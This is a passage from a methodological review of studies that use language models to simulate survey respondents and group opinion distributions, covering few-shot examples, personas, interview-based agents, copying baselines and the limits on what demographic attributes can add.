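On OpinionQA, every model did worse with the examples. On the GSS, the examples helped Mistral-7B, made little difference to Llama-2-13B and hurt the other two. Llama-2-7B did worse than guessing on both surveys.

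The fine-tuned column is a useful comparison because both methods used the same earlier polls. Suh and colleagues picked the five examples from the 3,229 Pew questions they used to fine-tune the models. Fine-tuning closed at least 49 percent of the gap in every case, so the earlier polls contained a good deal of information about the new answers, but five questions in a prompt conveyed very little of it to these models.

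The difference in readout probably explains much of why examples helped in one study and not in the other. Suh and colleagues took the name-only results from log-probabilities, but had the models write out percentages when the prompt contained examples. The two columns therefore differ in both prompt and readout, and text predictors without post-training may be bad at writing percentages in a fixed format. Suh and colleagues also suspect the format. Meister and colleagues left out some smaller open models they had tried because the models could not follow the instructions. The 7-billion-parameter version of Llama 2 wrote a usable distribution only 52 percent of the time, and the 13-billion-parameter version did so 83 percent of the time.

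The examples were also different. In the benchmark, the examples for OpinionQA could come from the same poll as the new question. Suh and colleagues took theirs from other polls, and for the GSS from another organization's polls. A pollster planning a new survey would also have to take examples from other polls, so the weaker result should worry her somewhat, even though she would use a stronger model.

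Neither experiment establishes what a closed model from 2026 would do. Suh and colleagues tested no closed models, and the closed models in the benchmark date from 2024 or earlier.

*Group Preference Optimization*, by Zhao, Dang and Grover (2023), also predicts a new group's opinions from a small number of its answers. But according to Suh and colleagues, the method involves training on survey data, so its main results do not show the effect of examples in a prompt alone.

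### What the examples add

Examples can help simply by showing a model what kind of reply to write. The benchmark seems to have controlled for this. Liu and colleagues, who built their prompts on the same structure, published the wording, and their name-only prompts also contain five examples, taken from a random group, with an instruction to use them only for the format. So the gain from the real examples doesn't come from learning the format. It could still be slightly inflated if the random group's percentages influenced the models and made the name-only estimates worse.

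So a model could use the examples in at least three ways. It could infer the group's views on the subject and apply them to the new question, pick up how the group tends to answer in general, as with the books, or find a near-duplicate of the question among the examples and copy its answer.

This method depends heavily on which old questions are available. In one prompt that Suh and colleagues print, the group is white Americans, and the new question asks how well Hispanics and Asians get along with each other. The nearest old question asks how well the people who design artificial intelligence programs take account of the experiences and views of Hispanic adults, and the next nearest asks the same about Asian adults.

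| Designers take account of the views of | Very well | Somewhat well | Not too well | Not at all well | Not sure |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Asian adults | 7.8% | 21.6% | 13.8% | 6.9% | 50.7% |
| Hispanic adults | 5.0% | 16.0% | 20.3% | 9.0% | 50.5% |

These two distributions are about 0.09 apart, so using Asian adults' answers as the prediction for Hispanic adults would give a smaller error than the best model in the benchmark makes on average.

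Copying either result to the new question would mean that half of white Americans are not sure whether Hispanics and Asians get along. That seems unlikely, because most people know little about who designs AI programs but have some impression of how their neighbours behave. The embedding model ranked these questions as similar because they mention the same groups and ask "how well". A model given them as examples has to attribute the high share of "not sure" answers to the subject of AI rather than to the group.

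Simple changes to the prompt could separate the three explanations:

| Change to the prompt | What it would test |
|---|---|
| Keep the name "Democrats" but give Republicans' answers as examples | Whether the model follows the examples or the name |
| Use unrelated questions with the same answer scale | How much of the gain comes from the group's general habits |
| Remove every example above a set similarity to the new question | How much of the gain comes from near-duplicates |

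Suh and colleagues offer a starting point for the last of these. They inspected pairs of similar questions by hand and found that a cosine similarity threshold of 0.87 caught every pair with the same meaning, along with some pairs with different meanings. This threshold is specific to their embedding model, so other models would need their own.

Neither team reports any of these tests for its few-shot prompts. Both used five examples throughout, so their results don't show whether two would have been enough or twenty would have been much better.

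### Copying the nearest question

The most important missing comparison is the simplest. Instead of giving the nearest old question to a model, a pollster can use its answers directly as her estimate:

estimate for G on q = D_G(q*)

Here q* is the most similar question that group G has already answered and that has the same answer options. A researcher could also average the group's answers to the five most similar questions.

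Few-shot conditioning on a group's earlier answers can make a model's predictions more accurate but still no better than copying the group's answers to the most similar earlier question. Suppose a group divides 40/30/20/10 on a new question. A model given only the group's name predicts 55/30/10/5, an error of 0.15. Given the group's earlier answers too, it predicts 46/28/17/9, an error of 0.06. If the group divided 45/30/15/10 on the most similar earlier question, copying those figures gives an error of 0.05.

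Neither Meister and colleagues nor Suh and colleagues report this copying baseline. They compare their models with a uniform guess, which uses no information about the group, while the few-shot prompt contains five of the group's real answer distributions. Beating the guess therefore doesn't show that the model contributed anything. Adding the baseline to the benchmark's own prompts would also be unfair if Meister and colleagues chose the five examples to differ from the right answer, because copying would then fail by design. A fair test would give both the model and the copying method the nearest questions, without filtering them by their answers.

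Two studies from 2026 did compare models with simpler methods that rely on earlier answers, although both gave the models individual people's answers instead of a group's totals. In *Can LLM-Simulated Respondents Pre-Test Survey Questions?*, Bafna, MacComas and colleagues (2026) used a yearly survey of Baltimore-area residents to build 1,271 simulated respondents, each from one real resident's demographic profile and answers to 258 questions in 2025. GPT-4.1 then answered 22 questions that were new in 2026. The team registered the predictions before the 2026 survey began, so the model cannot have seen the results.

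GPT-4.1's predictions had a rank correlation of 0.71 with the real answers, where 1 means the model put the questions in the right order, from the lowest average answer to the highest, and 0 means its order was unrelated to the real one. Two statistical baselines that used only the 2025 responses scored 0.22 and 0.19, so GPT-4.1 predicted the order much better than simple statistics did from the old answers alone.

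Bafna and colleagues also ranked the questions by how much people's answers varied. GPT-4.1 scored only 0.31 on this ranking, which was not statistically significant. Its simulated respondents agreed with one another more than real people do.

This does not show how well copying would work for a national pollster. Some of the new questions were about things like whether residents had opened their windows in the past day, and an earlier survey may well have no similar question. Copying works poorly when even the nearest earlier question is quite different, but it should work much better on Pew's polls, where the nearest question may differ by a single word. Ranking questions by their averages is also easier than matching the share of people who chose each answer.

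Lehtonen and Buder-Gröndahl (2026), in *LLMs as survey respondents*, tested newer models on two surveys of 21 or 22 questions, one on automated vehicles and one on light electric vehicles. They revealed about 20, 50 or 80 percent of each respondent's answers (roughly 4, 11 or 17 questions) and had Gemini 3.7 Flash, GPT-5.6 Luna and Mistral 4 Small predict the rest. The competing method, which used only embeddings, turned every possible answer into a sentence and chose the one most similar to a sentence made from the respondent's known answers.

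In the survey on automated vehicles, all three models beat this method however many answers they were given. In the survey on light electric vehicles, no model clearly beat it with about 4 known answers. Gemini and GPT-5.6 Luna clearly beat it with half the answers known, but only Gemini did with 80 percent known. Going from 4 known answers to 11 improved the models' predictions in both surveys. Going from 11 to 17 made a statistically significant difference only for Gemini on light electric vehicles.

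Lehtonen and Buder-Gröndahl point out that the automated-vehicle data are public and the other data are not, so the models may have done better on the public data partly because those data, or similar studies, were in their training data. They measure agreement with individual respondents, and the curve for a group's distribution could look different. Still, the embedding method held up best with about four known answers in an unpublished survey, which is similar to a few-shot prompt with five examples from a pollster's private data.

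A pollster with an old survey can run the missing comparison herself. She hides the group's answers to one question, predicts them from its answers to the others, and repeats this for every question in the survey. She scores four predictions: the model's when given only the group's name, the model's when also given example answers, the group's answers to the most similar question, and the average of its answers to the five most similar questions. If the old survey is public, the model may have memorized the answers, which would raise its scores above what it would get on new questions but wouldn't affect the two copying methods. The test also needs a limit on how similar the other questions can be to the hidden one, based on how similar her new questions will be to the old ones. If the new questions will be very different, near-duplicates within the survey would inflate the scores for both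 copying and the model with examples.

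## Adding ideology and a person's own earlier answers

A pollster with an old survey usually has each respondent's answers as well as the group's totals. She can write a separate prompt for each person, with that person's background, politics and earlier answers, and add up the predictions instead of showing the model the totals. Hwang, Majumder and Tandon (2023), in *Aligning Language Models to User Opinions*, tested how much each kind of information helps. They gave individual records from OpinionQA to text-davinci-003, one of the closed models from the original OpinionQA test.

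### Profiles and past answers

Hwang and colleagues sampled 100 people for each of OpinionQA's 15 topics. They set aside a fifth of each person's answers, up to 16, for use in the prompt and had the model predict the rest. The prompt listed facts about the person ("Age: 30-49", "Political party: Republican"), then the person's earlier opinions, and asked which answer this person would choose. Demographics covered region, sex, age, education, race, citizenship, marital status and income, while ideology covered party and political outlook, such as conservative or liberal.

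Some prompts included all the answers set aside, and others included only the three or eight that an embedding model picked as most similar to the new question. The second column of scores merges neighbouring answers, so "very likely" counts as correct for someone who said "somewhat likely". The margin of error is about one point.

| Information in the prompt | Exact answer | Neighbours merged |
|---|---|---|
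| Nothing about the person | 43% | 62% |
| Demographics and ideology | 47% | 65% |
| Demographics, ideology and all set-aside answers | 51% | 69% |
| 3 most relevant answers | 51% | 67% |
| 8 most relevant answers | 52% | 68% |
| Demographics and 8 most relevant answers | 53% | 69% |
| Ideology and 8 most relevant answers | 53% | 69% |
| Demographics, ideology and 3 most relevant answers | 53% | 69% |
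| Demographics, ideology and 8 most relevant answers | 54% | 70% |

Demographics and ideology together added four points of exact accuracy, and the eight most relevant answers added another seven. Three relevant answers without a profile matched the exact accuracy of a full profile with up to 16 answers not selected for relevance. Selecting answers for relevance raised exact accuracy from 51 to 54 percent but merged accuracy only from 69 to 70, so relevance mostly helped the model judge how strongly a person held a view.

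The experiment provides less evidence on whether demographics or ideology helps more, because Hwang and colleagues published no individual score for either one alone. The closest comparison starts from the eight relevant answers, where adding either demographics or ideology raised exact accuracy by one point. This comparison is uncertain because the prompt that the appendix labels "demographic-only" also gives the person's party and ideology. By contrast, the feeling-thermometer experiment with ChatGPT found that political characteristics alone did about as well as a full profile. The two results are compatible, since someone's earlier answers about guns or taxes already reveal much of their politics.

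Hwang and colleagues did test party alone on a different task, predicting the answer that most members of a party gave. The model was right on 58 percent of questions about Democrats, 55 percent about independents and 52 percent about Republicans. They report an average accuracy of 56.6 percent with a party in the prompt and 54.9 percent without one. But the unweighted average of the three party scores is also 54.9 percent, so the small gain is doubtful.

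The value of a profile varied a lot by topic. These are exact accuracies:

| Topic | Nothing about the person | Demographics and ideology | Plus 8 relevant answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Political views | 41% | 51% | 52% |
| Guns | 40% | 51% | 63% |
| Views on gender | 43% | 44% | 57% |
| Gender and leadership | 50% | 45% | 59% |
| Automation | 44% | 49% | 48% |

On political views, the profile provided nearly all of the improvement. On the two gender topics, the profile helped little or made the predictions worse, and the improvement came from the person's own answers.

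Earlier answers can also mislead the model. One Black Democrat had said that "supporter of rights for LGBT people" did not describe him or her well. Given only the profile, the model correctly predicted that this person would accept the description "supporter of the Black Lives Matter movement". Given the earlier answers as well, it predicted that the person would reject it.

All the earlier answers came from the same poll as the answers the model had to predict, so some of the seven points may come from near-duplicate questions. Hwang and colleagues don't report how accurate it would have been to copy each person's earlier answers to similar questions, or to predict the most common answer for everyone.

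### People who match on paper

A profile helps a model predict a person's opinions only to the extent that people with the same profile agree. Hwang and colleagues give the example of two Asian women, both political independents. Asked how important it is for gun owners with children at home to keep all their guns unloaded, one said "essential" and the other "important but not essential". A model given only their shared profile has no basis for predicting different answers.

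Across all pairs of people with the same demographics, Cohen's kappa was about 0.4 to 0.5, well above chance but far from full agreement. For ideology, Hwang and colleagues counted two people's opinions as similar if 70 percent of their answers matched. By that standard, 47 percent of pairs who shared an ideology disagreed about guns, 62 percent about political views and 87 percent about biomedical and food issues.

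Averaged over the 15 topics, 33 percent of pairs with the same ideology had similar opinions, compared with 24 percent of all pairs. The difference was large for political views (38 versus 16 percent) but almost zero for privacy (22 versus 21 percent). Adding ideology to a persona should therefore help much more with some polls than with others.

Hwang and colleagues also stress that about 80 percent of pairs with similar opinions had different ideologies. This doesn't show that ideology hardly matters, because only about 16 percent of all pairs shared an ideology. If ideology had no effect on opinion, one would expect a figure near 84 percent.

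### Two-hour interviews

For *Generative Agent Simulations of 1,000 People*, Park, Zou and colleagues (2024) collected far more about each person. They recruited 1,052 Americans for two-hour interviews with an AI interviewer, which used a script sociologists had written for the American Voices Project and asked follow-up questions of its own. The interviews began with the participant's life story and went on to subjects such as race and policing. Participants' answers totaled about 6,500 words on average. To build a digital twin of each participant, Park and colleagues put the whole transcript in the prompt and told the model to imitate that person.

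Each participant also answered 177 questions from the General Social Survey, and answered them again two weeks later. People gave the same answer only 81 percent of the time, so Park and colleagues divided each model's accuracy by the participant's own consistency:

normalized accuracy = share of answers the model gets right / share the person repeats

| What the model knew | Normalized accuracy |
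|---|---|
| Interview transcript | 0.85 |
| Age, gender, race and political ideology | 0.71 |
| A short paragraph the participant wrote about himself or herself | 0.70 |

The interview agents got 69 percent of the answers right, which is 0.85 on the normalized scale, though many people quote that score as "85 percent accurate". The demographic agents got about 58 percent right, and random guessing would get 27 percent, or 0.33 on the normalized scale. The interview closed a little under half the gap between the demographic agents' accuracy and the participants' own consistency.

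Normalized accuracy can also exceed 1. Suppose a woman answers "yes" to a yes-or-no question nine times out of ten. Two of her answers will agree 82 percent of the time (0.81 + 0.01), but a model that always predicts "yes" will be right 90 percent of the time, so its normalized accuracy will be 1.10.

In the first version of the study, interviews also beat survey answers. For 100 participants, Park and colleagues built agents from each person's survey answers, leaving out every question in the same category as the one being predicted. These agents scored 0.76, while interview agents scored 0.79 even when four fifths of the transcript was randomly removed.

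A 2026 revision, retitled *AI Simulations Grounded in Rich Self-Reports Increase Accuracy and Reduce Distortion*, changes that conclusion. Park and colleagues repeated the work with Claude Opus 5.5, a current closed model, and found no significant difference between prompting with interviews and prompting with survey answers. Interviews gave 69.4 percent accuracy on the General Social Survey, and combining them with survey answers added about three points. This time they removed only the questions the model had to answer and left the rest of the category in the prompt. That change may partly explain why survey answers did better than before, since Hwang and colleagues had found that a few closely related answers help most.

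This helps pollsters, who are more likely to have old questionnaires than two-hour interviews. Park and colleagues paid participants $60 for the interview and the first round of questions. But their survey agents had well over a hundred answers per person. Pew Research Center's 2026 test added 71 variables to each panelist's profile, which is closer to what a large polling organization would have on file.

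The revision also shows why a thin profile is a poor basis for imitating someone. For 200 participants, Park and colleagues compared each agent's answers with the real person's and with those of a model that knew nothing about the person:

| Agent built from | Agrees with the uninformed model | Agrees with the real person |
|---|---|---|
| Demographics | 75% | 61% |
| Interview and survey answers | 64% | 73% |

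The participants agreed with themselves 80 percent of the time. With a demographic prompt, the model's answers were thus closer to its default answers than to those of the person it was meant to imitate.

Interviews work partly because the model can retrieve some answers from the transcripts. Park and colleagues estimate that the transcripts state the answers to about one survey question in ten and give a basis for inferring the answers to about four in ten. For instance, a participant who mentions being a full-time student probably has no supervisor at work. The researchers removed 27 questions that closely resembled the interviewer's. Three of the researchers have since founded Simile, which develops simulations of this kind. They designed the study, collected the data and did the first analysis before founding Simile, and made the revision afterwards.

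### Predicting unseen answers in Taiwan

Ku, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Silicon Sampling via Cross-Survey Transfer*, tried the cheaper approach outside the United States, using a telephone survey of 1,206 Taiwanese adults conducted after the January 2024 elections. For each respondent, the prompt gave five background facts and the answers to 28 questions, and the model predicted the answers to 14 others. Both sets of questions come from the same survey, despite the method's name. Each of the 14 had at least one related question among the 28. For example, when the model predicted trust in the executive branch, the prompt included how much the respondent trusted other institutions.

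They compared three open models with a random forest, a method that combines many decision trees. The forest was trained on about 960 other respondents, including their answers to the target questions. The language models were given no such examples. The last column divides the standard deviation of the predictions by that of the real answers, so a value below 1 means the predictions vary less than the real answers.

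| Method | Exact answer | Within one step | Relative spread |
|---|---|---|---|
| Most common answer for everyone | 46.6% | – | – |
| Logistic regression on background facts | 47.0% | 83.1% | 0.38 |
| Gemma 3, 27 billion parameters | 47.6% | 86.2% | 0.67 |
| gpt-oss, 120 billion | 51.3% | 85.2% | 0.85 |
| Qwen3.5, 27 billion | 52.1% | 85.7% | 0.84 |
| Random forest | 58.3% | 88.2% | 0.72 |

Ku and colleagues point out that the best language model reached about 90 percent of the forest's accuracy without any training on Taiwanese respondents. The result is less impressive against a baseline of always guessing the most common answer, which the forest beat by 11.7 points and Qwen3.5 by 5.5. The prompts also included how the whole population had answered each target question, so a model could have matched that baseline by choosing the most common answer. A pollster with a new question would not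 have those figures.

Background facts apparently included the respondent's party but were nearly useless here. Party still mattered for some subjects. The language models averaged 67 percent on which party would best improve welfare and 63 percent on whether the government had handled COVID-19 well. They averaged only 23 percent on where respondents stood between independence and unification with China, while the random forest scored 56 percent.

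That question has an 11-point scale, which makes exact answers harder to predict, but the forest used the same scale. Ku and colleagues considered whether safety training made the models evasive because the subject is sensitive. When they removed the models' tendency to refuse requests, Gemma's accuracy on the question rose from 12 to 18.5 percent, but that of gpt-oss fell from 28 to 19 percent, so safety training is not a sufficient explanation. Users of closed models cannot run this check.

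### From individual accuracy to group totals

The random forest in Taiwan was the most accurate method, but its predictions varied less than those of two language models that were wrong more often. Predicting each person's most likely answer can reduce variation in this way, as in the 40/30/20/10 example. Knowing an earlier answer from each person reduces the problem but doesn't remove it.

In an invented group of 100 people, 60 support a policy and 40 oppose it. Of the 80 who answered "yes" to an earlier question, 56 support the policy, compared with 4 of the 20 who answered "no".

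| How the model predicts | People it gets right | Predicted support | Total variation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Likeliest answer, earlier answer unknown | 60% | 100% | 0.40 |
| Likeliest answer, earlier answer known | 72% | 80% | 0.20 |
| Random draw from the group's 60/40 split | 52% | 60% | 0 |
| Random draw from each person's own chances | 60% | 60% | 0 |

The last two rows leave out sampling noise. The method that predicts the most people's answers correctly overstates support by 20 points, because it counts all 80 people in the "yes" set as supporters, including the 24 who oppose the policy.

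Two short formulas explain this. Let a be the number of opponents the model takes for supporters, b the number of supporters it takes for opponents, and N the size of the group. Then

accuracy = 1 − (a + b) / N

total variation = |a − b| / N

Accuracy depends on the sum of the two kinds of error, while the error in the group total depends on the difference between them. In the second row, a is 24 and b is 4, so accuracy is 72 percent and the distance is 0.20. A model that made 20 errors of each kind would be right about only 60 people but would match the group's split exactly. Better information can improve both measures, as in the first two rows, but a rise in accuracy does not by itself mean that the group total has improved.

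For this reason, the scores from Hwang and colleagues cannot show whether including a person's earlier answers brings a simulated group closer to the real one. Hwang and colleagues report how many individual answers the model got right, but not what share of the simulated group gave each answer.

In their revision, Park and colleagues measured the spread and distribution of the model's answers, and both were closer to the participants' when the prompts included interviews and survey answers. With demographic prompts, Claude Opus 5.5's answers had 70 percent of the real spread, and their distributions differed from the participants' by an average of 0.31 of an answer step. With interviews and survey answers, the spread rose to 87 percent and the difference fell to 0.16. About half the distributional error remained, even with a two-hour interview and a long questionnaire for every person. The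 model also tied opinions too closely to ideology. The average correlation between the two was 0.26 among participants, 0.57 with demographic prompts and 0.38 with interviews and survey answers.

Averaging each person's percentages keeps the minority answers, and it usually improved the totals in Ahnert and colleagues' experiments. In the example, 80 people with a 70 percent chance of support and 20 with a 20 percent chance add up to 60 supporters. But a model that is overconfident about each person will still give a lopsided total.

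### A few agents for a whole population

Simulating every respondent may also be unnecessary. Nguyen, Tschiatschek and Singla (2025), in *Prompt Optimization Across Multiple Agents for Representing Diverse Human Populations*, looked for a small set of agents that together cover a population's range of opinion. Each agent is the same model, prompted with a few real answers and told to act as the person who gave them. The prompts contain no demographics or ideology.

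They took 500 people from one of OpinionQA's polls, with 77 questions about politics, and used 40 questions to choose the agents and 37 to test them. They scored a set of agents L by

g(L) = (1/|H|) Σₕ min over l in L of dist(h, l)

where H is the set of people and dist(h, l) measures how far agent l's answers are from person h's. Each person counts only toward the nearest agent. The most thorough version of the method that builds one agent per person has three steps:

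1. For each person, find the one, three or five of that person's answers that make the model imitate him or her best on the 40 questions.
2. From these 500 candidates, pick the agent that reduces g the most.
3. Keep adding whichever agent reduces g the most, until there are enough.

Picking one agent at a time does not always find the best set, but it is guaranteed to achieve at least 63 percent of the best possible reduction from those candidates, because each agent helps less when added to a larger set. On the 37 unseen questions, the chosen agents came significantly closer to the 500 people than the strongest baseline, which also picked agents one at a time but from a random pool. A random set of different agents did better than one agent run repeatedly. Nguyen and colleagues plot these errors but do not give the numbers.

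Nguyen and colleagues used Gemma 3 with 12 billion parameters, an open model. The method needs only text, so it would also work through a closed model's interface, but step 1 takes a lot of computation. With three answers per agent, trying the options for 500 people takes about 2.3 million model answers. Picking each person's answers at random instead takes about 20,000. On their hardware, the full search needed more than three hours per selected agent, and random selection needed about three minutes.

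A low g does not mean that the agents' answers match the group's distribution. Suppose 90 of 100 people hold one view and 10 hold another. Two agents, one for each view, bring g to 0, but counting their answers equally gives an even split, an error of 0.40. To estimate the group's shares, a pollster would have to weight each agent by the number of people nearest to it on the questions she has already asked, here 90 and 10. Nguyen and colleagues report distances between people and agents on OpinionQA, but do not test whether agents weighted this way would reproduce the poll's percentages.

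## Which attributes and wordings change the answers

Pollsters who lack a person's earlier survey answers to include in the prompt have to describe their simulated respondents with attributes such as age, religion or party, and decide which attributes to list and how to word them. An attribute can help only if people who differ on it tend to answer differently, which limits how much any model can gain from it.

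### The most an attribute can add

Researchers usually express this limit as R², the share of the variance in people's answers that an attribute explains. For two groups of equal size and a yes-or-no question it is

R² = d² / (4m(1 − m))

where d is the gap between the two groups' shares of "yes" and m is the share of "yes" in the whole public. Here are two invented questions, for a public that is half Democrats and half Republicans:

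| | Stricter gun laws | Longer library hours |
|---|---|---|
| Democrats who say yes | 90% | 55% |
| Republicans who say yes | 10% | 45% |
| Whole public | 50% | 50% |
| R² | 64% | 1% |
| Individuals guessed correctly, party unknown | 50% | 50% |
| Individuals guessed correctly, party known | 90% | 55% |
| Error of using the public's split for either party | 0.40 | 0.05 |

Telling a perfect model a person's party improves its guesses by 40 points on guns but only 5 on library hours. The last row shows the most that knowing the party can reduce the error in group totals, measured as total variation distance. For library hours, if a pollster already has the national figure, knowing the party can reduce the error by at most 0.05.

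Real models make errors, so a party label can easily make the estimates on the library question less accurate. Suppose a model given the party estimates 80 and 20 percent on guns and 65 and 35 percent on library hours, and each estimate is off by 10 percentage points. The national figure is off by 40 points on guns and 5 points on library hours, so the model's estimates are more accurate than the national figure on guns but less accurate on library hours.

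The measured steering gain can still exceed the limit, because it includes any correction of errors the model made about everyone. If the unsteered model assigns 90 percent to "yes" on the library hours question, naming Democrats in the prompt cuts its error for them from 0.35 to 0.10. That gain of 0.25 is five times the gain from knowing the party alone.

R² also makes attributes look less useful for estimating group totals than they are, because it squares the gap between groups. On an evenly split question, an R² of 10 percent means a 32-point gap between the two groups. Knowing a person's group raises the share of correct guesses about individuals only from 50 to 66 percent, but a pollster who used the national figure for both groups would be off by 16 points for each.

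### Ratings, polls and votes

Hu and Collier (2024), in *Quantifying the Persona Effect in LLM Simulations*, measured this limit for ten datasets in which people had rated short texts, for example for how toxic or how polite they were. They fitted the regression

rating = α + β·x + u + ε

where x holds the rater's persona variables, such as age, gender and sometimes political attitudes, and u is a separate adjustment for each text. The persona variables explained between 0.5 and 10.6 percent of the variance, and less than 10 percent in nine of the ten datasets. The text itself often mattered far more, explaining up to about 70 percent. For comparison, persona variables explained 72 percent of the variance in how Americans voted in 2012, although that regression also included attitudes and behaviour.

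Hu and Collier then had six models, two of them closed, predict individual ratings with and without the rater's persona in the prompt. They used 600 ratings from each of four datasets. The figures are the R² between each model's predictions and the real ratings, so higher is better.

| Task | GPT-4, no persona | GPT-4, persona | GPT-3.5, no persona | GPT-3.5, persona |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Toxicity, first dataset | 0.56 | 0.53 | 0.53 | 0.49 |
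| Toxicity, second dataset | 0.16 | 0.12 | 0.12 | 0.12 |
| Irony | 0.03 | 0.05 | 0.04 | 0.03 |
| Politeness | 0.34 | 0.33 | 0.28 | 0.28 |

The only significant improvement in the table is GPT-4's on irony. Measured by average error, GPT-3.5 also improved on the second toxicity dataset, from 1.12 to 0.97 points on a five-point scale. Averaged over all six models, the persona reduced this error by 0.05 to 0.22 points in each of the three tasks with a rating scale. In a follow-up with four open models, the gains were slightly larger on texts that raters often disagreed about than on other texts.

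Rating a tweet is different from answering a poll, so Hu and Collier repeated the test on 21 questions from the 2012 ANES, with 600 respondents and two sets of persona variables. The models predicted the human answers better when the persona variables explained more of the variance in those answers. Tulu-2-dpo-70b, an open model, explained about 81 percent as much variance as a regression fitted to the real answers, although it was given none of them. But where the regression explained less than 10 percent of the variance, the models' predictions often explained none.

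The limit comes from the human data, so it applies to GPT-6 as much as to GPT-3.5. A newer model might get closer to the limit, or even exceed the figure from Hu and Collier's regression. That regression somewhat underestimates what the attributes can explain because it ignores interactions between them, such as religion mattering more among older people.

### Eight demographic facts

A persona made only of demographics leaves out what best predicts political opinions. *Assessing the Reliability of Persona-Conditioned LLMs as Synthetic Survey Respondents* (Taday Morocho, Cima and colleagues, 2026) tested such personas on the American part of the World Values Survey. Each persona listed up to eight facts about a respondent: gender, age, education, employment, occupation, income, religion and ethnicity. Two open models, Llama-2-13B and Qwen3-4B, then answered 31 questions as that person, which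 gave more than 70,000 respondent-question pairs. The baseline was the same prompt without these facts.

| Method | Exact answer, no persona | Exact answer, persona | Partial credit, no persona | Partial credit, persona |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-13B | 37.0% | 36.6% | 62.1% | 61.2% |
| Qwen3-4B | 39.1% | 39.8% | 62.7% | 62.7% |
| Random guess | 27.3% | – | 53.7% | – |

Partial credit counts a near miss on an ordered scale as partly right. Taday Morocho and colleagues find no significant overall difference between prompts with and without a persona, although they write in the abstract that personas significantly degrade performance "in many cases". The persona hardly changed performance on most questions but changed it a lot on a few. For instance, it helped both models pick the exact answer to the question about confidence in the United Nations.

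Adding the persona also hurt accuracy more for some subgroups than others. Llama's accuracy for people who had never had a job fell from 39.2 to 30.6 percent, the largest drop in any group, but there were only 13 of them. Accuracy rose slightly for some larger groups. Qwen's rose from 35.2 to 36.8 percent for Black respondents and from 40.3 to 40.7 percent for white respondents, which narrowed the gap between them. Llama's gap narrowed too, partly because it became less accurate for white respondents.

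Taday Morocho and colleagues are right that a stable average can hide changes in both directions, but their data show no general pattern of harm to minorities. The scores count individual answers, so they don't measure how well either model matched a group's opinion distribution. Both models are small, and one dates from 2023, so this is weak evidence about current closed models. But the design is easy to copy because it requires only text from the model.

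### Questions that divide the public

If the limit matters, personas should help more on some questions than on others. Fröhling, Rupprecht and colleagues (2026), in *When Persona Attributes Improve Population Alignment in Large Language Models*, tested whether they help more when people's answers vary more. For questions with unordered answers they measured variation by normalized entropy:

H = −Σᵢ pᵢ log₂(pᵢ) / log₂(n)

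where pᵢ is the share of people who choose answer i and n is the number of answers. It is 0 when everyone agrees and 1 when people divide evenly. A 90/10 split scores 0.47. Among Germans in the World Values Survey, objecting to unmarried couples as neighbours scored 0.06 and whether most people can be trusted scored almost 1. Fröhling and colleagues used a similar measure for ordered scales.

The researchers chose the ten questions with the most variation and the ten with the least from each of four surveys, two American and two German. Six open Qwen and Llama models with 3 to 70 billion parameters answered once for every real participant. Each persona contained five facts taken from that participant's other survey answers, which could include attitudes as well as demographics. For the baseline, the models answered the same number of times without a persona. The researchers then compared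 the simulated totals with the real ones, using a distance from 0 to 1.

With personas, the models came closer to the public's answers on the high-variation questions than on the low-variation ones. Without personas, they did better on the low-variation questions, which makes sense because a model that gives nearly the same answer every time does well when most people agree. On the low-variation questions in the American surveys, some of the personas seem to have pulled the models away from a default answer that was already about right. Averaged over all questions, personas improved the totals. The pattern had exceptions, such as the Llama models on the German General Social Survey, and the paper shows the sizes of these effects only in charts.

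An attribute may not help even when answers to a question vary widely. The gun and library questions above both divide the public evenly and so have the maximum entropy of 1, but party explains 64 percent of the variance in one and 1 percent in the other. Some of the improvement on high-variation questions may also have come from varying the prompts, which would spread out the models' answers even if the attributes were irrelevant. Fröhling and colleagues acknowledge that they did not test randomly chosen attributes.

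There is some evidence that the relevance of the facts mattered, though. The researchers compared six ways of choosing the five facts, and the choice of method made more difference on high-variation questions. The best method picked the facts most strongly correlated with the target question. Another statistical method, based on a random forest, also beat both methods that had the language model choose the facts. The models' choices also varied between runs. The smallest models named the same fact as most important only about 15 percent of the time, and the 70-billion-parameter Llama just under 60 percent.

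So a pollster should choose attributes from survey data instead of asking the model which ones matter. For a new question with no correlations yet, she could use those from a similar older question. Fröhling and colleagues did not test any closed model as a respondent, and used GPT-5.1 only to shorten survey questions into lines for the profiles. The limit on what attributes can add also applies to closed models, but the ranking of selection methods would need to be tested on them.

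### Names, labels and mock interviews

The same attributes can be worded in different ways. Lutz, Sen and colleagues (2025), in *The Prompt Makes the Person(a)*, sampled 47 earlier papers and found that their prompts differed mainly in how they introduced the persona and how they named the group. They combined three versions of each into nine prompts and tested them on five open post-trained models.

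The opinion test used 100 OpinionQA questions and eight groups defined by race and gender, and read the models' log-probabilities. These are the average Wasserstein distances for the best model, OLMo-2-7B, where lower is better and random answers scored 0.25.

| How the prompt introduces the persona | Surname and title ("Ms. Garcia") | Label ("a Hispanic woman") | Category and label ("a person of gender female") |
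|---|---|---|---|
| "You are …" | 0.14 | 0.14 | 0.14 |
| "Think of …" | 0.14 | 0.14 | 0.14 |
| A short interview | 0.14 | 0.12 | 0.12 |

In the interview version, an interviewer asks about the person's race and gender and the person replies, much as in two of the three OpinionQA prompts. This format reduced the distance by about a seventh, but only when the replies stated the group outright. Lutz and colleagues recommend the interview format. They report that surnames can also improve alignment but call them ethically fraught, and surnames made no visible difference to this model's survey answers.

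Indicating a persona's group with a surname, or writing the prompt as an interview, reduced stereotyping. Researchers asked five models to describe themselves as members of 15 groups, then counted the words that appeared significantly more often for each group than for white or male personas. These included "resilience" for Black personas and "heritage" for most groups that were not white. Surnames and interviews produced the fewest such words in all five models, and also made their number more similar across groups.

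When prompted with "You are a Hispanic woman" or "You are a Hispanic man", OLMo-2-32B wrote 72 percent of its self-descriptions in a language other than English, although the whole prompt was in English. When the prompt used the interview or a surname instead, it wrote all of the Hispanic self-descriptions in English.

A pollster can seldom use surnames, because they carry no information about party, education or income. They can also mislead the models, which described people living in France when given some surnames common among Black Americans. The interview avoids both problems and adds only a few words to the prompt.

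These results may not hold for closed models, which Lutz and colleagues did not test. The two larger models that did worst, Llama-3.3-70B and Gemma-3-27B, were further from the groups' opinions than random answers were. Llama-3.3-70B was good at finding the majority opinion, but in 88 percent of cases it put more than 0.999 of its probability on one answer. GPT-4's log-probabilities were also far too concentrated, so for a closed model like GPT-4, changing how the answers are read would probably matter more than changing the persona's wording. The closest evidence from a closed model is the earlier ChatGPT experiment, in which changing "You are" to "I am" made the simulated public less polarized but increased the overall error.

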